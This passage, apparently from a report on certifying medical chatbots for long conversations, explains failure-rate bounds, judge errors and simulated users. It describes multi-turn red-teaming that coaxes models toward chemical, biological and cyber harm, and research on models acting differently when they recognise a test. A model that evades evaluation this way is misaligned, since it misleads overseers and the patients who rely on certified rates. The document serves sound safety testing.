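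No test can prove that a chatbot responds to every test conversation as it would to a real one. Access to the model's internal calculations may give more evidence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently under test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved as it did with real users. An outside certifier would need the provider's cooperation to try this, and a method that works on a difference researchers created might not work on an unknown one. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test, and a certifier should be able to do the same.

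A test before release also can't cover users whom the conversation profile leaves out or a version that doesn't exist yet. The most direct check is to measure again in real use, as Williams and colleagues do by running the same grader on real conversations after release and comparing the results with their forecasts. A certifier could do this with conversations that patients had agreed to share. If a chatbot failed in one of every 1,000 test conversations but five of every 1,000 real ones, and the samples were large enough to rule out chance, the profile was wrong, the product had changed or the chatbot had behaved differently under test. The comparison couldn't show which of these had happened, but the clinic would know not to rely on the certified rate.

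## Statistical certificates for conversations

The clinic wants evidence that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 contains a failure within 60 turns. Once a tester has a conversation profile, a simulated user and a judge, they need to work out how many conversations to run and how many may fail. Statisticians have had an exact method for this since 1934, and several research groups now use it to issue certificates for language models. A statistical certificate is a confidence bound on the failure rate over a defined distribution of conversations, not a legal approval.

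### How many conversations it takes

If a chatbot fails in a share p of conversations, the chance that n independent conversations all go well is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For p = 7.1% and n = 50, that chance is 2.5%. A tester who sees no failure in 50 conversations can therefore set an upper limit of 7.1% on the failure rate, because a chatbot with a higher rate would get through all 50 without failing less than 2.5% of the time.

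This limit is the upper end of a Clopper–Pearson interval. For any observed number of failures, the upper end is the failure rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that many or fewer, and the lower end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that many or more. One failure in 50 gives an interval from about 0.05% to 10.6%. If testers use the method repeatedly, at least 95% of their intervals will contain the true rate.

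*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives the upper end for a clean record as 1 − (α/2)<sup>1/n</sup>, where α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. The formula halves α to allow for errors in both directions. The clinic only needs to know that the rate isn't too high, so it can put the whole 5% on the upper side. The limit after 50 clean conversations then falls to 5.8%. The table shows how many conversations a tester needs for stricter limits, at one-sided 95% confidence.

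| Failure rate to rule out | Conversations needed if none fails | If one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

Certifying the clinic's limit takes 2,995 clean conversations, or about 180,000 turns. This is feasible, since Salmani and Lewis ran 2,500 conversations of about 50 turns for each model and aim. A limit of one in a million would take about 180 million turns, which few testers could run.

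A rule that allows no failures will also reject many good chatbots. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000 conversations, half the clinic's limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 conversations without a failure. Even at 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. A tester can use a larger test that allows a few failures, but must plan it before testing begins. Adding conversations after an unwelcome failure until the results look better makes the stated confidence level wrong.

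Repeated attempts cause the same problem. If a provider submits 20 versions of a chatbot, each with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Providers also mustn't tune the chatbot on the conversations that certify it. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) puts a Clopper–Pearson limit on the share of attacks that a filter misses. It handles the tuning problem by splitting its examples into three separate sets: one for writing candidate instructions for the filter, one for choosing and certifying them, and one for a final check.

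### C3LLM, step by step

The best-known attempt to certify conversations in this way is C3LLM, a method that Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It measures how often a model reveals something dangerous to a person who asks a series of related questions. It starts from a scenario, which consists of one piece of harmful information that no chatbot should supply. The method then has five steps:

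1. Language models write questions that are related to the harmful information but milder. The researchers keep 100 for each scenario.
2. Software scores how similar the questions are in meaning and links pairs that are related without being near-duplicates. The result is a graph, a network of questions joined by links.
3. A sampling rule draws five different questions from the graph, in order.
4. The tester sends them to the model as one conversation. GPT-4o acts as judge, and the conversation fails if any reply reveals the harmful information.
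5. After 50 such conversations, the tester calculates the Clopper–Pearson interval.

A clinic could build a harmless version from questions about medicines. "Does ibuprofen raise blood pressure?" would link to "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" but not to "When does the pharmacy close?"

The sampling rule determines what kind of user the certificate covers. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues used four rules. The first picks questions at random, ignoring the links, and sometimes adds text meant to make the model less likely to refuse. The second follows the links, so that each question is related to the one before. The third does the same but always ends close to the harmful information. The fourth chooses the next question according to whether the model refused the last one. Each combination of a scenario and a rule is a specification, with its own 50 conversations and interval.

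The main tests covered 68 scenarios, 28 about chemical and biological harm and 40 about cybercrime. For each model and rule, the researchers took the median lower end and the median upper end across the scenarios in each subject. These are the results for the third rule.

| Model | Chemical and biological | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Premier | 1.3–16.5% | 0.1–10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 19.5–46.7% |
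| gpt-oss-120b | 4.5–24.3% | 30.9–59.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.5–45.7% | 43.2–71.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.9–50.8% | 54.3–81.3% |
| Mistral Large | 43.2–71.8% | 53.3–80.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the same median interval on chemical and biological scenarios under all four rules. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest interval in the main tests, 72.1–93.5%, on cybercrime under the first rule. Providers have since replaced these models, so the figures mainly show what the method can produce.

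Three of the six researchers work for Amazon, which also funded the project. Amazon makes Nova Premier, one of the two models the researchers call safest. They attribute Nova's low rates largely to built-in guardrails that block unsafe content. A buyer comparing Nova with the other models would want to know whether they had similar filters switched on.

The researchers also argue that tests of single questions greatly underestimate the risk. For Mistral Large on cybercrime, the lower end of the interval exceeded the failure rate on single questions by more than five percentage points in 151 of 160 specifications. But a conversation gives the model five chances to fail, so its failure rate would be higher even if the risk at each question stayed the same. Fixed five-question sequences are a fairer comparison, and the lower end exceeded their failure rate by more than five points in only 38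 of the 160 specifications.

In an experiment on one randomly chosen scenario, longer conversations raised the intervals for Llama, DeepSeek and Claude. For the same reason, this doesn't show that models get worse as a conversation goes on. More turns would raise the intervals even if the hazard stayed constant.

### What the interval covers

The interval bounds the average failure rate over the conversations that the sampling rule produces, but not how likely the model is to fail in the worst of them. In the middle scenario on chemical and biological harm, Claude Sonnet 4 failed in one conversation out of 50. If its true failure rate there were 2%, someone who started 100 separate conversations of the same kind would have about an 87% chance of making it fail at least once. An attacker who learned which sequence worked could then repeat it.

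A median of 95% intervals is also not a 95% interval for any quantity. No set of 50 conversations can produce DeepSeek-R1's published interval of 72.1–93.5%, because 42 failures give 70.9–92.8% and 43 give 73.3–94.2%. The published interval lies halfway between these because the median of 40 scenarios is the average of the middle two. It describes a typical scenario, and up to half of the scenarios could be worse. Each model has 272 separate intervals, from 68 scenarios and four rules, and about 14 of them could miss the true rate even if the testing were done correctly. A tester who wants one valid interval for a whole subject should draw a new scenario at random for every conversation and calculate the interval from the total.

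Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues also convert the failure rate into a number of conversations. They say an interval of 40–60% means that at least 40% of all possible sequences can lead to a catastrophic reply, and that there could be as many as 100<sup>5</sup>, or 10 billion, sequences. This follows only if every sequence is equally likely. Suppose there are ten possible sequences, and the rule picks one of them 40% of the time. If that one always fails and the others never do, the failure rate is 40%, but only one sequence in ten is dangerous.

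Their first rule would give every sequence the same chance if it added no text. The rules that follow links choose evenly among the questions linked to the current one, so each linked question has a 1 in 2 chance of coming next if there are two links, but a 1 in 50 chance if there are 50. These rules therefore make some sequences far more likely than others, so the interval can't be converted into a count.

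The interval also doesn't account for the judge's mistakes, because it limits only the rate of conversations that the judge labels as failures. If the judge catches only 80% of failed conversations, a certified limit of 1 in 1,000 on labeled failures means a limit of 1 in 800 on actual failures. False alarms can be an even bigger problem when failures are rare. A judge that wrongly flags one reply in 10,000 would flag about 0.6% of 60-turn conversations, if its errors were independent. In 2,995 conversations, that makes about 18 false failures, enough for a perfect chatbot to fail certification. Holding more conversations doesn't help, because a judge's systematic bias stays the same however large the sample, as *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) points out. Testers have to measure the judge's errors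 and correct for them.

### What counts as an independent conversation

The formula is valid only if the conversations are independent. Fifty conversations of 60 turns contain 3,000 replies, but a tester can't treat these as 3,000 separate trials, because each reply depends on what came before. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) makes this point about the steps of an AI agent. The solution is to count each conversation as one trial. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026) also uses the complete dialogue as the unit when predicting a speaker's emotions, because the turns are strongly dependent.

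Whole conversations can still be related to each other. Suppose a tester writes 100 patient stories and runs each one 30 times, producing 3,000 conversations. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) notes that repeated attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, since most of the difficulty lies in the task. At the extreme, if the story alone determines whether the chatbot fails, the tester has only 100 independent results. With no failures, the one-sided upper limit on the failure rate would then be 3.0%, about 30 times the clinic's limit. The paper addresses this by resampling whole tasks, with all their runs, when calculating the uncertainty. A simpler solution is to write more stories and run each once.

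A sound interval may also not hold for a different mix of questions. Claude Sonnet 4's results on the two subjects suggest this. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested it directly with a rule that lets a model answer on its own only if its stated confidence is high enough. On school science questions, Qwen2.5-7B passed a certification limit of 20% errors and had an error rate of 10.8% on test questions. When the researchers applied a confidence threshold from those questions to ones that invite common misconceptions, its error rate was about 31%. The clinic would face the same risk if its patients asked about subjects that were rare in the test.

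### Newer certificates

More recent work has made such certificates easier to write and extended them to other systems. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) present a programming language for describing what to sample and which replies are acceptable. They rewrote the C3LLM specifications in it, and it can also describe other tests. An assessor could then read exactly what a certificate covers, which is difficult when the sampling rule is part of a long program.

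Their new tests include models that interpret pictures for self-driving cars. They asked Qwen2-VL whether a right turn was possible in simulated scenes where the road was always clear. The interval for the rate of correct answers was 78–88% in clear weather and 3–10% in heavy rain. They report 200 samples for each test, but their 83.2% accuracy for clear weather would mean 166.4 correct answers out of 200, which is impossible. The drop in heavy rain is far too large for this discrepancy to matter.

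They also studied the randomness of replies by testing whether two language models, Llama and Qwen, would keep an email address private when a prompt pressed them to reveal it. With one reply per prompt at the models' default settings, the interval for the rate at which they kept it private was 94–99% for both. They then used *BEAVER* (2025), which calculates limits on the probability of an acceptable reply across everything a model could write in response to one prompt. Averaged over ten such tests, the intervals were 39–90% for Llama and 52–76% for Qwen. They expected the first intervals to be higher because the default settings select from only part of what a model could write. If a company changes those settings after certification, the certified rate may no longer apply.

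Nazeri and colleagues also study a single prompt, but they want a lower limit on the probability of a harmful reply that is certain. Sampling rarely provides one, because a sample with no harmful replies gives a lower limit of zero. Their software searches through possible replies, concentrating on those most likely to turn harmful, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. The true probability can't be smaller than this sum. In their experiments on small open models, the lower limits were at most about one in a million. The search can show that a model is capable of a harmful reply, and the examples it finds can help a provider fix the model. But the clinic needs an upper limit for a certificate, and this search doesn't supply one.

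### Proofs about small changes to a message

Sampling can miss rare unsafe conversations. To guarantee safety in the worst case, researchers often try to prove that small changes to a message can't make a model unsafe. A common method is to make many copies of the message, change a few characters at random in each, and measure how often the model's replies stay safe. Two messages that differ by a few characters produce largely the same random copies, so the result for one limits how much the result for the other can differ.

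In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) extend this to conversations. If, in every safe state of the conversation, the next reply is safe with probability at least p whatever small change the attacker makes, then k turns are all safe with probability at least p<sup>k</sup>. With p = 0.95, the guarantee is 60% for 10 turns and 8% for 50. They also prove that some systems are no safer than this bound, so a better guarantee needs extra assumptions.

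They propose two ways to raise the guarantee. The first divides conversations into clusters of similar states, with separate limits for staying in a cluster and for moving to another. In their worked example, this raises the guarantee for 20 turns from 12% to 24%. The second, called safety persistence, uses a safety margin, which is the distance between the current state of the conversation and the nearest unsafe one. If each turn stays safe and keeps a set share of that margin with probability at least β, the guarantee for k turns is β<sup>k</sup>. They present this as an improvement whenever β is larger than p.

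By definition, the worst-case β can't exceed the worst-case p, because a turn can't be more likely to stay safe and keep its margin than to stay safe. If β comes out higher in practice, the two figures must have been estimated differently. The persistence estimate comes from a sample of states, which can't establish a property of every safe state. Even if β = 0.98 were correct, it would guarantee safety in only about 30% of 60-turn conversations, whereas the clinic needs 99.9%.

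The more serious limitation is the narrow definition of a small change. The main experiments allowed edits of five characters, which covers a patient who mistypes "Can I stop taking my tablets?" but not one who returns three turns later with a new reason for stopping. Liu and colleagues state that their formal guarantee doesn't cover attacks that work through meaning. They tested such attacks over conversations of up to 20 turns and report that the models were safe more often than the guarantee required, but the proof doesn't extend to this experimental result.

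### Can short tests replace long ones?

Testing the two halves of the clinic's 60-turn conversations separately doesn't reduce the number of turns a tester has to run. Some tests would cover turns 1 to 30, and others would start from a prepared transcript and cover turns 31 to 60. This is sound in principle, because the survival probabilities of the two halves multiply, but the tester would still need 2,995 clean tests of each half to show a total failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

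The prepared transcripts also have to resemble the conversations that patients actually reach at turn 30. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study dangerous tasks that an AI agent can complete only by passing several milestones. Evaluators start the agent from a prepared state before each milestone and often see no success. The prepared states have to resemble those the agent would actually reach, a condition the researchers call the transport assumption, and they note that the test doesn't check it.

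That record is less reassuring if the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt than if it has to start over. Suppose a task has four milestones, the agent has failed ten attempts at each, and the target is at most a 1% chance of completing the task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports that target for up to 169 attempts at 97.5% confidence. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports it for only 10 attempts. A long conversation is probably closer to the second case, because anything the chatbot has already conceded stays in its input.

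Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also show why average success rates aren't enough when harm takes several steps. Suppose a chatbot harms a patient only if it first drops a warning and later recommends a dose, and separate tests find each mistake in 1% of cases. Multiplying gives a rate of 1 in 10,000. But if the same 1% of patients trigger both mistakes, perhaps because they write in a way the chatbot misreads, the real rate is 1 in 100. To multiply safely, the tester needs an upper limit on the probability of the second mistake that holds after every possible history, including those in which the first mistake has happened. Testing complete conversations avoids this problem because it directly measures how often both mistakes happen together.

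### Conformal calibration

Conformal methods use a set of checked examples to attach a guarantee to a system's next answer. The guarantee holds regardless of how the system makes its errors, as long as the checked and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same source and their order carries no information.

Mouzouni uses this approach to give an AI system a single "reliability level" for a task. The tester asks each question several times, say ten, groups answers with the same meaning, and takes the most common one. A person then checks that answer for 50 to 100 questions. The reliability level is the number of correct answers divided by one more than the number of questions, so 95 correct answers out of 100 give 95/101, or 94.1%. In his tests, GPT-4.1 reached 94.6% on school mathematics, and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano reached 66.5% on a test of general knowledge.

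Mouzouni describes the reliability level as a lower bound on how often the most frequent answer will be right. The bound holds only on average over many repetitions of the calibration, so a single calibration can overstate reliability. If a system is right 90% of the time, calibrating on 100 questions will give a level above 90% in about 45% of cases. A Clopper–Pearson limit is more cautious. For 95 correct answers out of 100, the one-sided 95% lower limit is about 90%.

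The reliability level also applies to the most frequent of several answers, whereas a patient normally sees only one. Mouzouni validated the method on single questions, and it isn't obvious how to extend it to conversations, because ten runs of the same 60-turn conversation would soon move to different topics, leaving no most frequent answer to check.

Guarantees for separate rounds don't combine automatically either. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which applies conformal methods to debates between AI models, states that its guarantee holds for each round chosen in advance and would need a correction to cover several rounds at once. As with AILuminate's top grade, even a small permitted failure rate at each turn adds up over 60 turns. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so it could hold for the clinic's patients as a whole and fail badly for those who write in a second language.

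*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) presents the conformal method closest to the clinic's problem, since it also concerns the time of the first failure. For each new prompt, the method predicts a minimum number of replies that the model should produce before the first unsafe one, and calibrates these predictions to hold for a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%. Replies to the same prompt may depend on each other in any way, as long as the prompts are independent. The method also allows for censoring if the tester's stopping point didn't depend on the replies.

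Davidov and colleagues tested the method on real data by repeatedly sampling Llama 3.2's replies to the same prompt, rather than by holding a dialogue. The mathematics would also work if a tester replaced each prompt with the opening of a conversation and counted turns instead of replies. The clinic could then learn which openings are likely to lead to an early failure, which a single overall rate doesn't show. But the clinic's strict limit makes this difficult. The paper's general theorem includes an allowance for chance in the calibration data, and reducing that allowance to 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence would take at least 21 million calibration conversations. The method may do much better in practice than the theorem guarantees, but a certificate can rely only on what has been proved. For the clinic's single overall limit, 2,995 clean conversations are enough.

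## Building a test that resembles real conversations

A run of 2,995 clean conversations shows that a chatbot meets the clinic's limit in conversations like the ones in the test, but not necessarily in others. If the test patients are politer than real ones, or never come back the next evening, the clinic learns little about how the chatbot will behave with its own patients.

### Who writes to the chatbot, and for how long

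The conversation profile has to state how long conversations run, what they are about, how often people return, and how they react when the chatbot refuses a request or suggests help. Providers have the best data on this but keep most of it private, so outside researchers often rely on public collections of real chats, such as WildChat and LMSYS-1M. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses about 1,000 English conversations from these two collections, on 16 subjects ranging from travel to mental health. The conversations average seven turns, but the study includes only those with at least four turns on a single task, so the average doesn't show how long people usually talk. Liu, Yun and colleagues also warn that the collections may not represent how people use chatbots now.

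The clinic would do better to start from its own records. A trial with a few hundred patients who agree to share their conversations would show how long the conversations are, what they are about and how much time passes between visits, although some patients might write less freely if they knew someone could read their messages. The tester should copy each patient's whole pattern of use from these records. If the patients who write every evening also have the longest conversations, drawing length and frequency separately would make such patients too rare in the test.

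Some of the most important patients are rare. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of roughly 1.2 million people a week who indicate a suicide plan or intent to ChatGPT. Suppose that one in 500 of the clinic's conversations is with a patient at risk of suicide. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about six. If the chatbot mishandled a fifth of such conversations, there would be a 26% chance that it handled all six correctly. These failures would also add only 0.4 per 1,000 to the overall failure rate, so the chatbot could still meet the clinic's limit.

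The tester should therefore run a separate set of perhaps 1,000 conversations with patients at risk and apply a separate limit to that set. To calculate the overall rate, the tester weights each set by its share of real conversations, here 0.998 for ordinary conversations and 0.002 for those with patients at risk.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a good model for writing such conversations. Clinicians wrote 106 situations in which a teenager turns to a chatbot, and noted whether each came from a real case, several cases, a common pattern or their imagination. A second clinician checked that the age, wording and level of risk sounded right. The researchers then produced 983 versions by varying how much the teenager disclosed and how they responded to offers of help and to refusals.

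A profile also needs to include how common each of these reactions is, because otherwise the overall failure rate is hard to interpret. Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a requirement in a situation if it failed in any of about nine versions, so their overall failure rate of 43.3% is probably well above the rate in a single conversation. In the versions where the teenager accepted an offer of help, for example, the failure rate was 19.9%.

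### Scripts, simulated users and people

A fixed script sends every chatbot the same messages, so anyone can repeat the test and compare the results. *InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) uses 17 scripted conversations with people who care for a relative, some more than 20 turns long. But a script can't react to what the chatbot writes. If the chatbot asks a carer whether she is safe and her next line is about her mother's tablets, the conversation no longer resembles a real one. Scripts can also make a chatbot look firmer than it is, as they did in Tang and colleagues' test of false beliefs.

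Simulated users can react, but they tend to be too easy to deal with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. The same AI agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers also gave details such as order numbers before the agent asked and seldom accused it of anything. Using a more capable model didn't reliably make the simulated customer more realistic.

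Liu and colleagues found similar differences in general chats. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. Six simulated users, each a general-purpose model told to play a person, wrote between 309 and 2,102 words and praised the chatbot far more often. A seventh, UserLM, was trained on real users' messages and came closer. Its pattern of feedback differed from real users' by 6.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 25.4 to 45.4 for the others. UserLM had an advantage because its training data and the test conversations both came partly from WildChat. The researchers also stopped every simulated conversation after ten turns, so the study can't show whether a simulated patient would still be convincing at turn 60.

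A cheerful simulated patient who lists all her medicines in her first message would make the clinic's chatbot look safer than it is, while an extremely stubborn one would make it look less safe. The clinic therefore can't assume that simulation will underestimate the chatbot's safety. The error may also differ between groups of patients. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated users made an agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. They were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

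Better instructions don't always make simulated users more realistic. Bentley and colleagues told simulated users how openly to talk about suicidal thoughts, but clinicians who read the conversations recognised the intended level of openness in only 36.5% of their ratings. When clinicians disagreed with the intended level of risk, they nearly always rated it lower. Reticent patients are the hardest to recognise as at risk, so a test that can't simulate them reliably may overstate a chatbot's safety. Zhou and colleagues told one simulator how real customers behave, and its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, although some features improved. But they also cite *SimulatorArena* (2025), in which simulators with detailed user profiles matched human ratings better.

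Mock and colleagues found a sensible compromise between scripts and free simulation. Clinicians fixed the opening message and a series of checkpoints, each with a fact to reveal or an aim to pursue. The simulated teenager wrote its own messages, responding to the chatbot while working toward the next checkpoint. Every chatbot therefore faced the same underlying case. In a comparison of two simulators, clinicians rated the chosen one "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the rest, but no teenagers checked the messages.

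Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and includes easy and hard cases. The clinic's tester could ask people of different ages and language backgrounds to play patients in 200 conversations. That is too few to check a failure rate of one in 1,000, but it would show whether real people share less, repeat themselves more or leave earlier than the simulated patients. If they do, the tester should correct the simulator before the main test.

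### The whole product, over several evenings

Mock and colleagues tested 18 chatbots through the interfaces that developers use, once without a system prompt and once with one that gave the user's age group and asked the chatbot to put a teenager's safety first. The system prompt reduced the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, but its effect varied widely by type of failure. Failures concerning emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, while failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. A tester who left out the clinic's system prompt therefore couldn't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount from each failure rate.

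Many companies keep their real prompts secret, so the researchers wrote this one themselves, based partly on principles that OpenAI has published. Neither figure therefore describes a finished product. The clinic's tester should use an ordinary patient account with the same prompt, filters and memory that patients will have, and continue each long conversation until after the software starts shortening old messages.

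Testing several sessions is harder. Madad's longest conversations cover three sessions, with the user returning after weeks or months, but the model receives the complete earlier conversation each time. A real product may pass on only a few stored notes. To test those notes, the tester has to close the chat, let the product store what it normally would, and open a new chat later. The wait can also matter, as with the three-hour condition on parental alerts in ChatGPT for Teens, so running a week of visits in one hour could give misleading results.

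Each simulated patient also needs a new account. Otherwise the chatbot might apply one patient's allergy to the next, and the conversations would no longer be independent.

### Separating length from content

To find out whether length or content makes a chatbot fail more often late in a conversation, the tester can make the same request in three settings:

- in a new conversation
- after a neutral conversation with the same number of turns and about the same amount of text
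- after the real conversation history

The difference in failure rate between the new and the neutral conversation is the effect of length, and the further difference between the neutral conversation and the real history is the effect of content. If the failure rates were 1%, 2% and 8%, length would account for one percentage point of the increase and content for six. The clinic would then look for a cause in what the histories contain, such as an early concession by the chatbot, before considering their length.

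The request has to make sense on its own, so "And after that?" wouldn't work. The neutral conversation might be about a holiday or a garden. The chatbot under test should write its own replies, because models can sometimes detect inserted ones. To avoid survivorship bias, the tester should also make the request in conversations where the chatbot has already failed.

This comparison works best for requests that should get the same answer in all three settings, such as whether a patient can stop a prescribed medicine without asking a doctor. The history should change the answer for the man who threatened his former wife and later asks where someone has moved. If the chatbot gives the same helpful reply in all three settings, it has ignored the threat.

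Mock and colleagues used a related method to measure the effect of the user's reaction. They ran a conversation until the chatbot refused something, then continued two copies of the conversation, one with a teenager who accepted the refusal and one with a teenager who pushed back. Without the system prompt, pushing back raised the failure rate by 11.8 percentage points on diagnosing mental-health conditions and by 9.7 points on medication advice. With the prompt, the increases were still 9.9 and 7.7 points.

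The copies were identical up to the refusal, so apart from chance, the difference must come from the teenager's reaction and what followed. Part of the difference may reflect extra opportunities to fail, because a teenager who accepts a refusal stops asking. The method also leaves out chatbots that never refuse, which could be the most dangerous ones.

### How well judges agree with experts

A full test produces roughly 180,000 replies, too many for clinicians to read, so testers usually have a language model judge them. In one of the stronger checks of such a judge, Bentley and colleagues had three clinicians rate each of 90 simulated conversations about mental health, many with users at risk of suicide. The conversations ended at 20 turns or 4,000 words. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81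 between the judge, GPT-4o, and the clinicians' majority view.

This is good agreement, but the four judges caught only 77% to 85% of the ratings that the clinicians placed in the most harmful category. All the researchers work for Spring Health, which developed the test and employs the clinicians who did the rating, so a check by outsiders would be valuable.

The rate at which a judge and an expert agree can be very misleading. If 95% of replies are safe, a judge that calls every reply safe will agree with a perfect expert 95% of the time but catch none of the unsafe ones. Mock and colleagues' judge matched the clinicians' majority on 91% of decisions, but most of these concerned whether a requirement applied to the conversation. For the 58 cases in which it did apply, alpha was 0.66. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a judge and experts agreed on 78% to 87% of cases, but Cohen's kappa, which also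 corrects for chance, was only 0.33 to 0.39. A certificate should therefore report the share of failures the judge catches and the share of sound conversations it wrongly flags.

Experts sometimes disagree with each other too. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) collected 488 ratings of single turns from 27 clinicians. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with a clinician's, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians. The paper concludes that the judge is at least as reliable as an independent clinician, which is fair, but that is a low standard. *TherapyGym* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.56 between its judge and experts who rated therapy skills in ten-turn dialogues.

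Low agreement between experts may mean that the requirement is too vague. For example, "the chatbot responds with appropriate care" is much more open to interpretation than "the chatbot doesn't recommend a dose." Mock and colleagues revised their requirements over 11 rounds with clinicians.

A judge can also be systematically strict or lenient. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) reports that a panel of model judges scored clinical safety nearly one level lower than clinicians did, and describes this as a desirable direction for an evaluation standard. Strictness may help a buyer who wants to find weaknesses, but a strict judge could reject nearly every chatbot under the clinic's limit. The direction can also vary within one test. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.1 rated the agent much more human-like than people did but was slightly stricter than they were about whether it had completed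 the task.

Replacing the judge with a simple rule isn't necessarily safer. The same customer-service test automatically checks the final database. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the cases that failed this check, although customers can also be wrong about steps they can't see.

Bentley and colleagues advise against using a model to judge itself or others from the same family. Mock and colleagues used a Claude model as the judge and a GPT model as the simulated teenager, even though both families were among those tested. Repeating the test with other models in those roles would make their comparison between chatbots more convincing.

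None of these checks comes close to 60 turns, and a judge might overlook more in a longer text. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence against this worry. It describes a detector that uses a language model's internal activity to decide whether a dialogue breaks a company's rules. The detector's F1 score, which is high only if it catches most violations and raises few false alarms, was 0.91 for dialogues of six or more turns and 0.85 for those of three or fewer. The detector also did slightly better on rules that require combining information from several turns than on other rules.

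Longer dialogues were no harder to label in this study, but they had only six turns. Their scores may also have been raised by a higher share of violations, since F1 tends to rise with that share. The detector wrongly flagged 41% of the acceptable dialogues on rules about HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, so a clinic couldn't rely on it alone.

A tester can check whether length affects the judge's accuracy by planting the same dangerous reply at turn 5 in some transcripts and at turn 55 in others. If the judge misses more of the late replies, the tester should give it shorter passages along with the earlier facts it needs, or use more human readers.

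### Correcting the judge's errors

False alarms add up over a long conversation, even if length makes no single reply harder to label. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of sound replies, each independently, will fail 63% of sound conversations with 100 replies (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>) and 45% of those with 60. If the false alarms cluster in certain conversations, such as those in which patients joke about death, the judge will fail fewer sound conversations.

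A sample checked by people can correct an estimated failure rate. Let p be the true share of failed conversations, s the share of failed conversations that the judge catches, and f the share of sound conversations that it wrongly flags. The share it flags altogether is

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

which gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the judge flags 10% of conversations. Clinicians read a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations without seeing the judge's labels. The tester uses their ratings to estimate that the judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of sound conversations. The corrected failure rate is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 6.7%. Out of 1,000 conversations, about 67 failed, and the judge flagged 53 of those along with 47 sound conversations.

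This correction works well when failures are fairly common. If the true false-alarm rate were 6% instead of 5%, the estimate would fall from 6.7% to 5.4% and still be useful. But the clinic's limit is 0.1%, and an error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-alarm rate would shift the estimate by about as much as the limit.

For such a strict limit, people have to check every conversation that the judge flags. If their checks are correct, this removes the false alarms but not the failures that the judge missed. To estimate how many it misses, the tester can add transcripts with known failures to the ones it reviews. If the judge catches 180 out of 200, the tester can be 95% confident that it catches at least about 86% of such failures. To show that real failures are below 1 in 1,000, the tester then has to show that confirmed failures are below 0.86 in 1,000, which takes about 3,500 conversations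 without a confirmed failure instead of 2,995. Because either of the two estimates could be wrong, the combined confidence is at least 90% rather than 95%.

The known failures used to test a judge must be as subtle as real ones, because a judge that catches every recommendation to take 50 tablets may still miss one that doubles the normal dose.

### Secrecy, repeatability and cost

A provider that knows the test conversations in advance can train its chatbot to handle them, so a certifier should publish the profile, the requirements and the scoring rules but keep the individual conversations secret. Madad published the scenarios and the judge's instructions and withheld only the exact phrases that count as encouraging emotional attachment, to make the test harder to game. A provider could still train its chatbot on the published scenarios.

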